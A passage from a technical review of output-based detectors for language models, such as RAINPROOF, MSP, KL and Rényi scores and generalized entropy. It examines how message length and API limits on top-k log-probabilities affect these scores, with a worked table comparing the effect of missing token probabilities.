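
All three failed badly on spam, which was apparently easier for the model to predict than ordinary messages of similar length. Likelihood detected spam much better in Zhang and colleagues' tests, possibly because they didn't divide it by message length.

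These results can't be used to determine how much length affects output-based scores, because Saghir gives no unmatched values for them. The results also exclude Rényi divergence, Fisher-Rao distance and any score computed from a generated answer. Length could matter for RAINPROOF because its projection averages the output distributions over the whole answer, and an average over three tokens depends much more on the particular words than an average over fifty. Short answers might therefore look anomalous even on familiar topics, so tests of RAINPROOF should compare texts of similar length.

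The projection measures distance from normal examples, so tight clusters could also be a problem for it. Measuring distance to only the nearest examples doesn't necessarily prevent this. On the ironic tweets, Saghir also tried the average distance to the ten nearest normal texts, which had an AUROC of 0.415.

### When only the most likely tokens are available

Darrin and colleagues favor output-based detection partly because companies often offer models through an API (a programming interface), which hides the model's internal features. But APIs usually hide most of the output distribution too. For example, the API specification in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) provides log-probabilities for a chosen number of the most likely tokens at each position.

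Access to output probabilities also varies between models from the same company. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that a request for the log probabilities of the top twenty tokens works with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error that GPT-5 models can return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A detector that uses these probabilities may therefore stop working when the operator upgrades the model.

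Even twenty tokens are too few for RAINPROOF's recommended settings. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and its API returns one token with a probability of 0.80 and nineteen with 0.01 each. The other 49,980 tokens have a total probability of 0.01. The table compares the case where almost all of that 0.01 belongs to one token with the case where the missing tokens share it equally.

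| Score | One missing token has almost all of it | All missing tokens share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KL from uniform, T = 1 | 9.72 | 9.61 |
| Rényi from uniform, α = 0.5, T = 1 | 8.69 | 4.37 |
| Rényi from uniform, α = 0.5, T = 2 | 7.92 | 0.11 |

The missing 1% of probability doesn't affect MSP and barely changes the KL divergence. With the settings that Darrin and colleagues recommend (last row), the same API response could produce a score of 7.92 or 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 10.8.

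Merging the missing tokens into one outcome gives 4.37 at T = 1, the lowest value consistent with the response. This doesn't work at T = 2, because the user would need the probability of each missing token to calculate the new probabilities of even the twenty known ones.

The projection has a similar problem when a token is likely in the new text but missing from the stored list. At α near 0, the projection ranks texts almost as KL(new‖stored) does. Suppose the missing token has a probability of 0.4 in the new text, and the least likely token on the stored list has 0.005. The missing token's stored probability could then be anything up to 0.005. The token adds 0.4 × log(0.4/0.005) = 1.75 to the divergence if that probability is 0.005, but 7.00 if it is 10⁻⁸.

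Scores that need only the most likely tokens avoid this problem, and they don't necessarily perform worse. Liu and colleagues varied how many alternative tokens their best score used to detect wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.688 with ten alternatives, 0.692 with 1,000 and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary. This suggests that the probabilities of unlikely tokens aren't always useful, although the score also needs the model's internal features, which most API users can't access. When only twenty token probabilities are available, generalized entropy (GEN) is a safer choice than RAINPROOF with guessed probabilities.
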